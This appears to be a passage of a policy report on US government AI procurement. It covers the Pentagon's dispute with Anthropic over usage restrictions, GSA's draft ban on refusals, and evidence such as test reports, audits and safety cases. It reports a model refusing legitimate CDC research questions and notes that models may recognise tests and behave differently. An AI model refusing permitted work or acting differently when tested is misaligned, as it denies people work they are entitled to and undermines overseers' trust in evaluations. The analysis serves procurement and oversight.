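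The benefits agent's ban on touching bank accounts caused no such trouble, because the agency wrote it. The trouble comes from limits the seller sets. Some are terms of use, which the customer promises to follow. Others are technical, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or training that makes the model decline them. Only the technical limits can interrupt a task. Terms of use alone don't stop the software from doing what the user asks, so the seller can only complain or go to court afterwards.

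### What Anthropic refused to drop

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began over the terms of use. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The usage policy for the department's version, Claude Gov, was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

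Anthropic had no technical way to enforce those two restrictions. It couldn't see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything.

The department accepted this arrangement for about two years, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement to bring AI into use across the department. That fall, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services.

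Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two restrictions in his emails to the department. He thought Claude could not conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company's concern was partly about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This second concern is about what the law should be, so a better model would not resolve it.

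In its legal complaint, quoted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic put more weight on reliability, stating its judgment that Claude "cannot safely or reliably be used" for either purpose. The company also told the California court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its objection was not purely technical.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.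 Amodei publicly refused on February 26 but acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### The designation and two court rulings

On February 27, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on March 3 under two statutes.

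10 U.S.C. § 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may do so, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic challenged its supply-chain risk designations in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other, and this difference in wording explains a good part of the different outcomes.

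The department's written case was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and wrote that the company had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.

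The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic answered with evidence the government did not rebut. According to that evidence, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the department has deployed it. The model doesn't change on its own, and updating it means installing a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government then shifted its argument to the risk of Anthropic delivering an update it had secretly subverted.

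On August 27, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and that Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition in § 3252. The judge was struck by an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote of the contract talks, "I think we are very close here". But the ruling left the department free to choose its AI vendors, so it doesn't prevent the department from insisting on "any lawful use" and buying from companies that accept that term.

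The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 on September 25, holding that the statute does not require malice. According to Mondaq, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the department's operations even if Anthropic can't access a deployed model. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation, which is nearly the opposite of what the California court found.

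The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found this concern reasonable because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252.

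The California record makes the evidence about refusals look weak. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in that record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) also points out that the majority cited refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. Still, a model did refuse to help public health researchers with legitimate work because its maker had tuned it for the general public, and a soldier could face the same kind of refusal when the consequences would be much worse.

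The ruling may also affect what sellers are willing to disclose. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use FASCSA against domestic vendors whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements. Anthropic similarly argued, in asking the full court to rehear the case, that the decision puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A seller that knows its model is unreliable at some task now has a reason not to disclose it, because a restriction based on that knowledge could count against the seller. Buyers who want proof of safety need sellers to disclose such problems voluntarily. The effect on disclosure may be small, since the court was dealing with a restriction on use and not with an honest list of failure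 modes.

### The position in December 2026

The FASCSA designation appears to remain in force. Anthropic petitioned for rehearing on October 13, and the government opposed the petition on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). A permanent injunction blocks the § 3252 designation and the orders that followed from it.

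Contractors have received slightly different advice about what this means for them. National Law Review advises treating the FASCSA order as an active compliance requirement. Mondaq says a contractor has no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a defense contracting officer directs it to in writing. Whichever reading is right, a contractor that uses Claude in defense work would be wise to find out now where it does so.

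The department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. In May it made agreements for classified networks with eight other companies. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10 and that he expected the move to be finished that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic.

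Hegseth's January memo also calls for "any lawful use" language in the eight agreements, to the extent that they buy AI services. That language permits the department to use a model for any lawful purpose, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply with every request. A company could sign it and still deliver a model that declines one request in fifty.

### GSA's ban on refusals

GSA tried to close that gap for civilian agencies with a draft clause in March 2026. The clause would have given the government a license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, as quoted by Mondaq, a system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or its AI provider. The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the seller.

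Mondaq's analysis concluded that the ban would not have forced anyone to retrain a model. The ban targeted the layers around the model, such as filters, use restrictions and the seller's standing instructions to it. But a user who gets a refusal usually can't tell whether it came from a filter or from training, so an agency would have had trouble proving a violation.

The ban also conflicted with the draft's requirement for truthful answers. Providers often make a model decline certain questions because they have found that it answers them badly. If a seller removed a refusal about drug interactions, for example, the system would comply with the ban but might give patients wrong doses. The draft had no rule for choosing between the two duties.

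GSA seems to have dropped the ban in its June revision. Crowell & Moring's summary of that draft doesn't list the ban and describes a much narrower license, limited to the purposes in the contract and the model's commercially available features. A seller could reasonably argue that the refusals built into its commercial product come with those features. Because the September clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, a seller that needs a usage restriction should get it into the contract itself.

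### OpenAI's limits and the request for fewer refusals

OpenAI, which works with the department, said in a July 8 statement that its defense contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast. The first two limits closely resemble the two that Anthropic refused to drop, and the third goes beyond them.

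These limits appear to conflict with "any lawful use." Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review, so directing one can be lawful. If OpenAI's contract bans this only where law or department policy already forbids it, the ban adds no new restriction on the department. If the ban is absolute, the department accepted from OpenAI much of what it punished Anthropic for demanding.

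In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal with the department "safety theater", according to the California court's order. But he wrote the memo within hours of losing the department as a customer to OpenAI.

*Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in September on documents about the department's request to the company. Such a request need not conflict with OpenAI's published limits. A model tuned for the public might refuse to explain how a particular explosive works, and a sensible buyer would want that refusal removed for a bomb-disposal team. But "fewer refusals" is a poor specification, because a seller can meet it by removing whichever refusals are easiest to remove. The buyer should instead list the tasks it needs the model to complete.

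### Who should decide

The argument for the government starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither has much power over the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. The institute, which filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, adds that a vendor that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it can endanger an operation even without intending sabotage.

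A commander who plans around a tool also needs to know that it will work, and a refusal halfway through a mission could be worse than never having had the tool. For this reason, Anthropic's proposal to handle exceptions by phone was a bad idea, even if the company would always have granted them.

However, companies routinely decide what to sell, and nobody calls that a veto. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, and it has since moved. The veto argument is stronger when a department depends on one supplier, as Michael admitted the Pentagon had depended, or when every capable supplier insists on the same limit.

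Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its own model. In a January email, Amodei said that the company's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that it was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise. Similarly, an engine maker that refuses to certify an engine above a certain temperature isn't usurping the air force's authority. A model can also fail at a lawful use, because the law seldom addresses whether a particular model can tell a soldier from a farmer with a shovel.

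Limits on the model can also guard against misuse. "Any lawful use" does not cover unlawful orders, so in principle both sides want a model to refuse those. But the model receives only a prompt, so it can't verify that a judge signed a warrant or that the user has the authority he claims. If it treats every request as lawful, it will help a rogue official, but if it requires proof every time, honest officials will stop using it. A restriction on bulk surveillance blocks some abuses without requiring the model to assess anyone's legal authority, but it also blocks some lawful work.

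A developer usually has better evidence about what its model can do reliably, while elected officials seem to have the better claim to decide whether a lawful use is desirable. Anthropic based its restriction on weapons mostly on evidence about the model, but it based its restriction on surveillance partly on a view of what the law should be. A company has a weaker claim to decide that for the whole government, though it remains free not to sell.

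### A contract that lists the refusals

A contract could deal with much of this by listing the permitted refusals, testing them before award and naming who may change the list. The text might read:

> The system shall decline the requests described in Attachment A and shall complete all other authorized requests within its operating envelope.

> Before award, the Offeror shall demonstrate that the system declines at least 99% of test requests covered by Attachment A and no more than 1 in 1,000 of the other authorized requests.

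> Only a modification signed by both parties may change Attachment A.

The attachment has to describe requests precisely enough for two testers to sort them in the same way. "Harmful requests" would be useless. For a model on a military network, it might begin like this, along with some requests that the model must complete:

| Request | Right response | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how a captured bomb works | Complete | The department |
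| Plan a cyber operation that a commander has authorized | Complete | The department |
| Select and engage targets without an operator | Decline until the model passes agreed tests and the weapon passes senior review | The department, after both steps |
| Build profiles of Americans in bulk | Decline | Both parties, by signed modification |
| Falsify a record of who approved a strike | Decline | Nobody |

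Tests should cover both required refusals and completed tasks, because a seller could pass the first kind with a model that refuses nearly everything and the second with a model that refuses nothing. The test requests should come from the customer's real work. Trying fifty of the CDC researchers' questions on the commercial model before they started using it would probably have revealed the agency's problem in an afternoon.

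The row on targets would replace the standoff between Anthropic and the department with a test. If Anthropic is right that Claude can't yet do this reliably, the model will fail, and the department should want to know that. If a later model passes, the company loses its main reason for the restriction. The two sides would still have to agree on a passing score, and a company with moral objections might insist on one that no model could reach.

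Exceptions need a better procedure than a phone call to the vendor. The contract could name a senior official who may authorize them in writing, with notice to the vendor within 30 days where secrecy rules allow. A vendor that objects could end the contract on six months' notice but could not interrupt service before then. This would protect a commander from suddenly losing service in the middle of an operation, and would let the vendor eventually stop supplying a use it considers wrong. Six months is also the longest transition Hegseth allowed when he cut off Anthropic.

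The remaining risk comes from updates. A deployed Claude model doesn't change by itself, so the department can keep the version it tested and test each new version on the same requests before switching. A subverted update might pass these tests and misbehave later. But the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the government faces the same problem with the vendors that replaced Anthropic.

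The row on bulk profiles is the hardest to settle. As long as Hegseth's memo stands, a defense contracting officer can't easily sign a contract that forbids a lawful use, and Anthropic has refused to sign one that allows every lawful use. No test will resolve this disagreement, but Congress could by deciding which kinds of AI surveillance are lawful. Both sides could then accept "any lawful use" with less to argue about. Until Congress does so, the solicitation should state which restrictions the department will accept, so that a company that finds those terms unacceptable can decline to bid.

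## The evidence a seller could deliver, and who checks it

Once an agency has specified how fast a system must stop and which requests it must decline, the seller has to show that the delivered version meets those terms. The easiest way is to sign a statement that it does. The most demanding is probably a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

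A contract can order either one as a deliverable, just as it orders the software. Defense contracts do this with a form called the Contract Data Requirements List. Each entry identifies a document and specifies its contents, its due date and whether the government must approve it. A civilian agency can put the same details in a table in the statement of work. It should also make acceptance depend on the documents it cares about, or it may pay for an agent months before the test report arrives.

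### Self-attestation and the lesson from cybersecurity

For the benefits-claims agent, a self-attestation might be a single sentence certifying that the agent stops within five seconds of a stop command. It shows that someone at the company was willing to sign, and it can support a fraud claim if that person knew the sentence was false. But the signer may be honest and wrong, since a company that has never timed its agent can sincerely believe the agent is fast. The agency can get a little more out of the signature by asking what lies behind it:

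> The attestation shall identify the tests, dates and software version on which the signer relied. If the Contractor ran no tests, the attestation shall say so.

The Defense Department's first cybersecurity rules for contractors only required companies to attest that they were secure, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024). The department relied on these attestations until 2019, when auditors examined nine contractors and found that they were not meeting many of the required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then created three levels of assessment. It assigned low confidence to a company's assessment of itself, medium confidence to a government review of the company's security plan with an interview, and high confidence to an on-site check.

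The department also proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which most suppliers would have needed an audit before they could win a contract. Suppliers and agencies objected to the bureaucracy and to the use of outside auditors. The department then revised the plan, cutting the number of suppliers needing an audit from 221,286 to 78,085.

The version that began to appear in contracts in November 2025 still lets companies that hold only basic contract information assess themselves. Most companies that hold more sensitive information will need a certificate from an accredited private assessor, and government assessors inspect the few at the top level. The department scheduled private certificates to become a general condition of the relevant new contracts from November 10, 2026.

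A contractor's own security score can differ widely from an outside assessment. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110, but a consultant it had hired later put the score at −142. In 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to resolve fraud allegations, according to the Justice Department.

Self-attestation will probably work even worse for AI. A company can check its settings to see whether staff log in with a second factor, but it has to test an agent to find out how often it opens the wrong file. Certification will also be harder to apply to AI. A CMMC Level 2 assessor checks 110 controls, and no accepted list of that kind exists for agent behavior. CMMC also certifies a company's networks, which change more slowly than a hosted model.

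Schoemaker recommends matching the strength of the check to the risk, which seems right. He criticized Biden-era guidance for applying the same minimum practices to an assembly-line sorting arm and a missile seeker. A signature may be enough for a tool that translates an office newsletter, but not for an agent that can delay money someone needs for rent.

### Model documentation

Companies that train models usually publish a document about each one, often called a model card or system card, that lists its intended uses, test results and known limitations. A seller can attach it to an offer at almost no cost. It is most useful to a buyer as a source of ideas for tests. If the maker reports that the model loses track of long documents, the agency should include some very long claims in its tests.

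The document describes the model, not the agent that the seller built with it. The maker's test results come from its own setup, with different instructions and tools. Makers also write for other readers. The governance framework that OpenAI publishes, for example, concerns catastrophic and "systemic" risks as California and European Union laws define them. Those risks don't include a letter with the wrong appeal deadline, so a seller could attach the whole framework without providing any information about benefit claims.

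The contract can call for a short supplement in which the seller states which of the maker's listed limitations matter to this agent and identifies a control for each. A seller that can't write this supplement probably hasn't read the model card. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and an official who files a famous company's system card without reading it comes close to doing that.

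### Test reports

A useful test report identifies the exact version and configuration, explains how the seller chose the test tasks, and lists every failure with its log. It is evidence of how that version behaved on those tasks. How far the result extends to next month's claims is a statistical question that depends on the number and mix of tasks.

A seller can produce a misleading report that contains no false statements. It might run the test ten times and submit the best run, or use clean forms that a colleague typed for the test. It might tune the agent on the same 500 claims that it later reports as a test. Unlike a hydraulic pump, a model can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. If every test claimant is named Jane Sample, for example, the agent may do better in the test than it will at work. OpenAI now recommends that developers track this problem during training,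 according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

The contract can prevent most of these tricks by fixing the plan beforehand:

> The Contractor shall follow the approved test plan, report every run it starts and deliver the complete logs. The Government may repeat any test with claims that the Contractor has not seen.

The right to repeat tests is probably more valuable to an agency than all the reporting duties, because repeating even one test in ten gives the seller a good reason to report the other nine honestly.

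### Hazard logs

A hazard log is a running list of what could go wrong. For each hazard, it records the severity, the control, the evidence that the control works, and the official who accepted the remaining risk. A defense contract can require one by citing Task 106 of MIL-STD-882E, which covers hazard tracking.

The hazard log links a specific danger to a specific control, which an overall test score can't do. An official worried about payments to the wrong bank account can look up that hazard, find the setting that denies the agent access to bank records and see who tested it. But the log covers only the hazards that someone thought of. An engineer might also mark a hazard "closed" after removing the agent's access to bank records or after only adding a line to the training manual, so the status alone doesn't show how strong the control is.

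If a hazard log shows no open hazards on the delivery date, the seller may have resolved them all, or someone may have cleaned up the log for the customer. To find out which, the agency needs to see the live log and its change history throughout the project, rather than a copy the seller prepared for delivery. The agency should also reserve the right to decide when the seller may close a critical hazard.

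### Independent audits

An outside auditor checks whether the seller's other evidence is true. For the benefits agent, the auditor might pick twenty stop tests from the report, find the original records, repeat a few of the tests, and ask engineers about failures missing from the hazard log. An audit like this can support a claim that the seller reported honestly, which the seller's own documents can't establish.

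An audit can establish less than a buyer might assume. Many audits check whether a company follows its own procedures, which may themselves be bad. The scope may also leave out what the buyer cares about most, such as the agent's connection to the agency's records. If the seller picks and pays the auditor, the auditor has an incentive to report favorably in order to be hired again.

The agency should approve the auditor and the scope of the audit, and bar the auditor from doing other paid work for the seller during the contract. The auditor should also send the full report to the agency and the seller on the same day. Without that term, the agency may receive a summary that the seller has edited.

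### How a safety case works

A safety case addresses whether the whole system is safe enough to use, which these documents could leave open even if all of them were accurate. It begins with a top claim about the system and divides it into subclaims specific enough to check, each with its own evidence. It then explains why the evidence supports each subclaim and why the subclaims together establish the top claim. A good case also records the doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call defeaters, and what the seller did about each.

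For the benefits agent, the top claim could read:

> Version 3.2 of the agent, as configured for the agency and used within its operating envelope, poses an acceptably low risk of stopping, misdirecting or wrongly denying a claimant's benefits, or of exposing a claimant's file.

The agency has to define "acceptably low", because the seller has an obvious interest in a generous definition. The measurable limits from the hazard analysis can do most of that work. The rest of the case might start like this:

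| Subclaim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't send money to the wrong account | Access settings, and failed attempts to reach bank records from test accounts | Another agency system may pick up bank details that a claimant writes on an address form |
| No wrong denial takes effect | Records of a caseworker's decision on every test denial, and results with planted errors | Caseworkers reviewed 15 cases an hour in the trial but may face 50 in a busy month |
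| The agent acts outside its permissions in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | Complete logs of the test tasks | Few of the test claimants shared a surname |
| Staff can stop the agent and repair what it did | Stop times from the connected systems, and a drill in restoring records | Some letters will already have gone out |

Even if the seller resolves every doubt in the table, the argument is incomplete, because a claimant can lose her benefits without anyone denying her claim. The agent might find a document missing from her renewal, send a standard letter asking for it, fail to recognize the document when it arrives, and keep sending the same letter until the benefit runs out. Each of those actions is within its permissions, and no caseworker sees the case because the agent never proposes a denial.

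A reviewer might find this in a few minutes by asking how else someone could miss a payment, but might never find it by checking the test reports one at a time, since every report is correct. The seller could repair the argument by adding and testing a subclaim that every renewal reaches a caseworker if the agent hasn't settled it within five days.

The doubt about surnames is easier to resolve because it concerns the evidence, and more testing can settle it. Some doubts will remain whatever the seller does. Nobody can recall a mailed letter, so the seller should estimate how many wrong letters could go out before staff stop the agent. An agency official should then decide in writing whether to accept that number.

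A contracting officer could order the case with text like this:

> The Contractor shall deliver a safety case of no more than 30 pages, with its evidence attached, at least 60 days before acceptance testing. The safety case shall list every doubt the evidence does not resolve.

> The Government may reject the safety case if it cannot trace a claim to evidence about the delivered version.

An agency could also reasonably ask for a two-page outline with the offer. A seller usually can't test the agent on the agency's own systems before award, but it can show that it understands how claimants might get hurt.

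A safety case can mislead a buyer more than a simple test report can, as Britain learned from an accident. The seller writes the case to reach a conclusion it needs, so it naturally looks for evidence that supports that conclusion. A neat diagram of claims can also make weak evidence look strong.

### British practice and the Nimrod

British defense contractors have delivered safety cases for decades. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 requires the contractor to produce one but leaves the methods largely to the contractor, as long as it can justify the result. MIL-STD-882E emphasizes hazard analysis and defined tasks more than a single overall argument. The British standard has also shaped the discussion of AI. Anthropic uses a definition from the UK's AI Safety Institute that requires a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case", which is nearly the defense standard's wording.

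On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger.

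The contractor, BAE Systems, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified when it handed over its work. The ministry's project team then rated the risk from the duct as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, accepted this without checking the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand and use, and suggested renaming them "risk cases".

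One crash doesn't show that safety cases are worse than the alternatives. The analysts had listed the duct as a hazard, as the method requires, but then mishandled it. They might have done no better with a checklist.

But a federal buyer could easily repeat the mistake. Instead of citing 30 years of flying, a seller would cite the millions of people who already use the model, which is poor evidence of how an agent built on it handles a renewal with a missing document. A seller paid on delivery of the safety case also has little reason to keep looking for problems. A page limit and a list of unresolved doubts would help somewhat. It would help more to pay an outside reviewer to spend two weeks trying to disprove the top claim, and to require the reviewer to report what they tried if they fail.

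### Safety cases for frontier AI

AI researchers have adapted the method to the most capable models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that strong controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, a developer might also rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers.

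At the smaller scale of a benefits agency, arguments from inability and control are the practical ones. The agent can't redirect a payment if it has no access to bank details, and requiring a caseworker's approval limits wrong denials even if the model is unreliable. An argument that the agent is trustworthy requires evidence about untested situations, and few sellers could supply much of it.

Most of this work concerns the companies that train models. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly excludes downstream developers, who build products on those models, from the "developers" it discusses. The seller of the benefits agent is probably a downstream developer. It would have to write its own safety case for the agent and rely on the model's maker for evidence about the model, which the maker may not want to share.

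The method is also young in this field. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate over it "nascent". Anthropic described its examples as sketches of an argument's structure and expected that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. That is far from what Haddon-Cave wanted, and a contracting officer seems unlikely to read a case that long.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The guidelines cover training methods, containment and monitoring.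 For example, developers should attack their own test environments to find gaps and keep unalterable records of what agents did.

Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Their performance reviews would consider the safety case and how they handled incidents. These incentives are sensible, but the reviewers all work for the company whose training run they would be stopping.

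In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release to customers. A federal buyer could ask to see the parts that concern the model it is buying. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, so a safety case that followed them would contain almost nothing about benefit renewals.

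The buyer might benefit more from copying specific rules. For example, under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and the same rule would suit an agent that changes claimants' records.

### The possible checkers

Whoever checks this evidence needs access to the right system, some independence from the people who want the sale to go through, and enough skilled staff. Somebody also needs the legal power to act on a bad result.

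| Checker | Access | Independence | Capacity | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying office | Delivered system and the agency's own cases | Independent of the seller, but under pressure to finish the purchase | Often few people who can test AI | Can refuse acceptance if the contract sets terms |
| Defense operational testers | Near-final system in realistic conditions | Separate from the program office | Central office lost about half its staff in 2025 | Major weapons programs need a report before full production |
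| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models from companies with agreements, often with safeguards reduced | Government body that depends on companies' cooperation | More than 40 evaluations by spring 2026 | None over a purchase by itself |
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before wider sharing | Government bodies | Undisclosed | None over a model's release |
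| Auditors under the White House accord | What the company allows | No government body appoints them | The accord sets no minimum | None |

**The buying office.** The agency that buys the benefits agent can test the delivered version on its own kinds of claims, and it's the only checker in the table that can refuse to accept that version. But its staff have usually promised to have the system running by a certain date. They may also have no requirement to test against. GAO found that in some cases companies had brought AI capabilities to agencies that had no specific requirement for them. An agency that starts with a product and writes the requirement afterwards will tend to require whatever the product already does.

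**Defense test organizations.** Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the program office would judge whether weapons work. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. A major weapons program generally can't go into full production until the director has reported on its operational tests, which makes this the strongest legal check in the table. But in May 2025, Hegseth cut the office to fewer than 50 people. The military services have their own test commands, which run most of the tests. The spare-parts agent would probably be too small to need the director's report, so its program office would have to ask a test command for help or hire a laboratory.

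The **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)**, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main contact for testing commercial models. On March 18, 2026, it signed a memorandum with GSA to support USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out AI models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA says the center will also help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and that other agencies will get checklists.

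The platform could spread good testing practice quickly. More than 25 agencies were using it in June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, according to *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026). GSA says employees can use it to explore models before their agencies decide what to buy. But exploring a chatbot on a shared platform is not much like testing an agent that can change an agency's own records. GSA says the partnership is also meant to speed up adoption, and neither announcement mentions a power to block a purchase.

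CAISI has unusually good access to AI models. It has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations when it announced the newest of these agreements, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so it can look for national security dangers. Testing these versions is a good way to find out the worst a model could do, but an agency would buy the version with the safeguards on.

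The results may never reach a contracting officer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that the center's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. A solicitation could address this by asking each seller to obtain the model maker's consent for the center to share its results with the agency. If a maker refused, the agency could take that into account.

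President Trump signed **Executive Order 14409** on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners.

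The order does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. An agency that refuses to buy a model is not imposing a license requirement, so the order probably leaves room for agencies to ask in a contract whether the model went through the test. TechTarget noted that it is unclear whether the testing will stay voluntary in practice for companies that sell to the government or bid for its contracts.

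Even then, the result would be of limited use to the benefits agency. A high score means a model is good at hacking, which helps the agency decide how tightly to restrict the agent's network access. It doesn't show whether the agent reads renewal forms correctly. The order provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers but doesn't mention contracting officers. The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

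**Private auditors under the White House accord.** On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with the president. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) and other accounts describe its four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

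The outside auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The audit covers the model maker's safeguards, not a product that another company builds with the model. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks. The auditors report to the board committee, and the published terms don't entitle a government customer to a copy.

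California may provide better rules for auditors. Governor Newsom signed two relevant bills on September 9, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent organizations to evaluate AI risks, though it doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with rules on independence, record-keeping and reporting. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026). A federal contracting officer could adopt AB 1405's independence rules before then.

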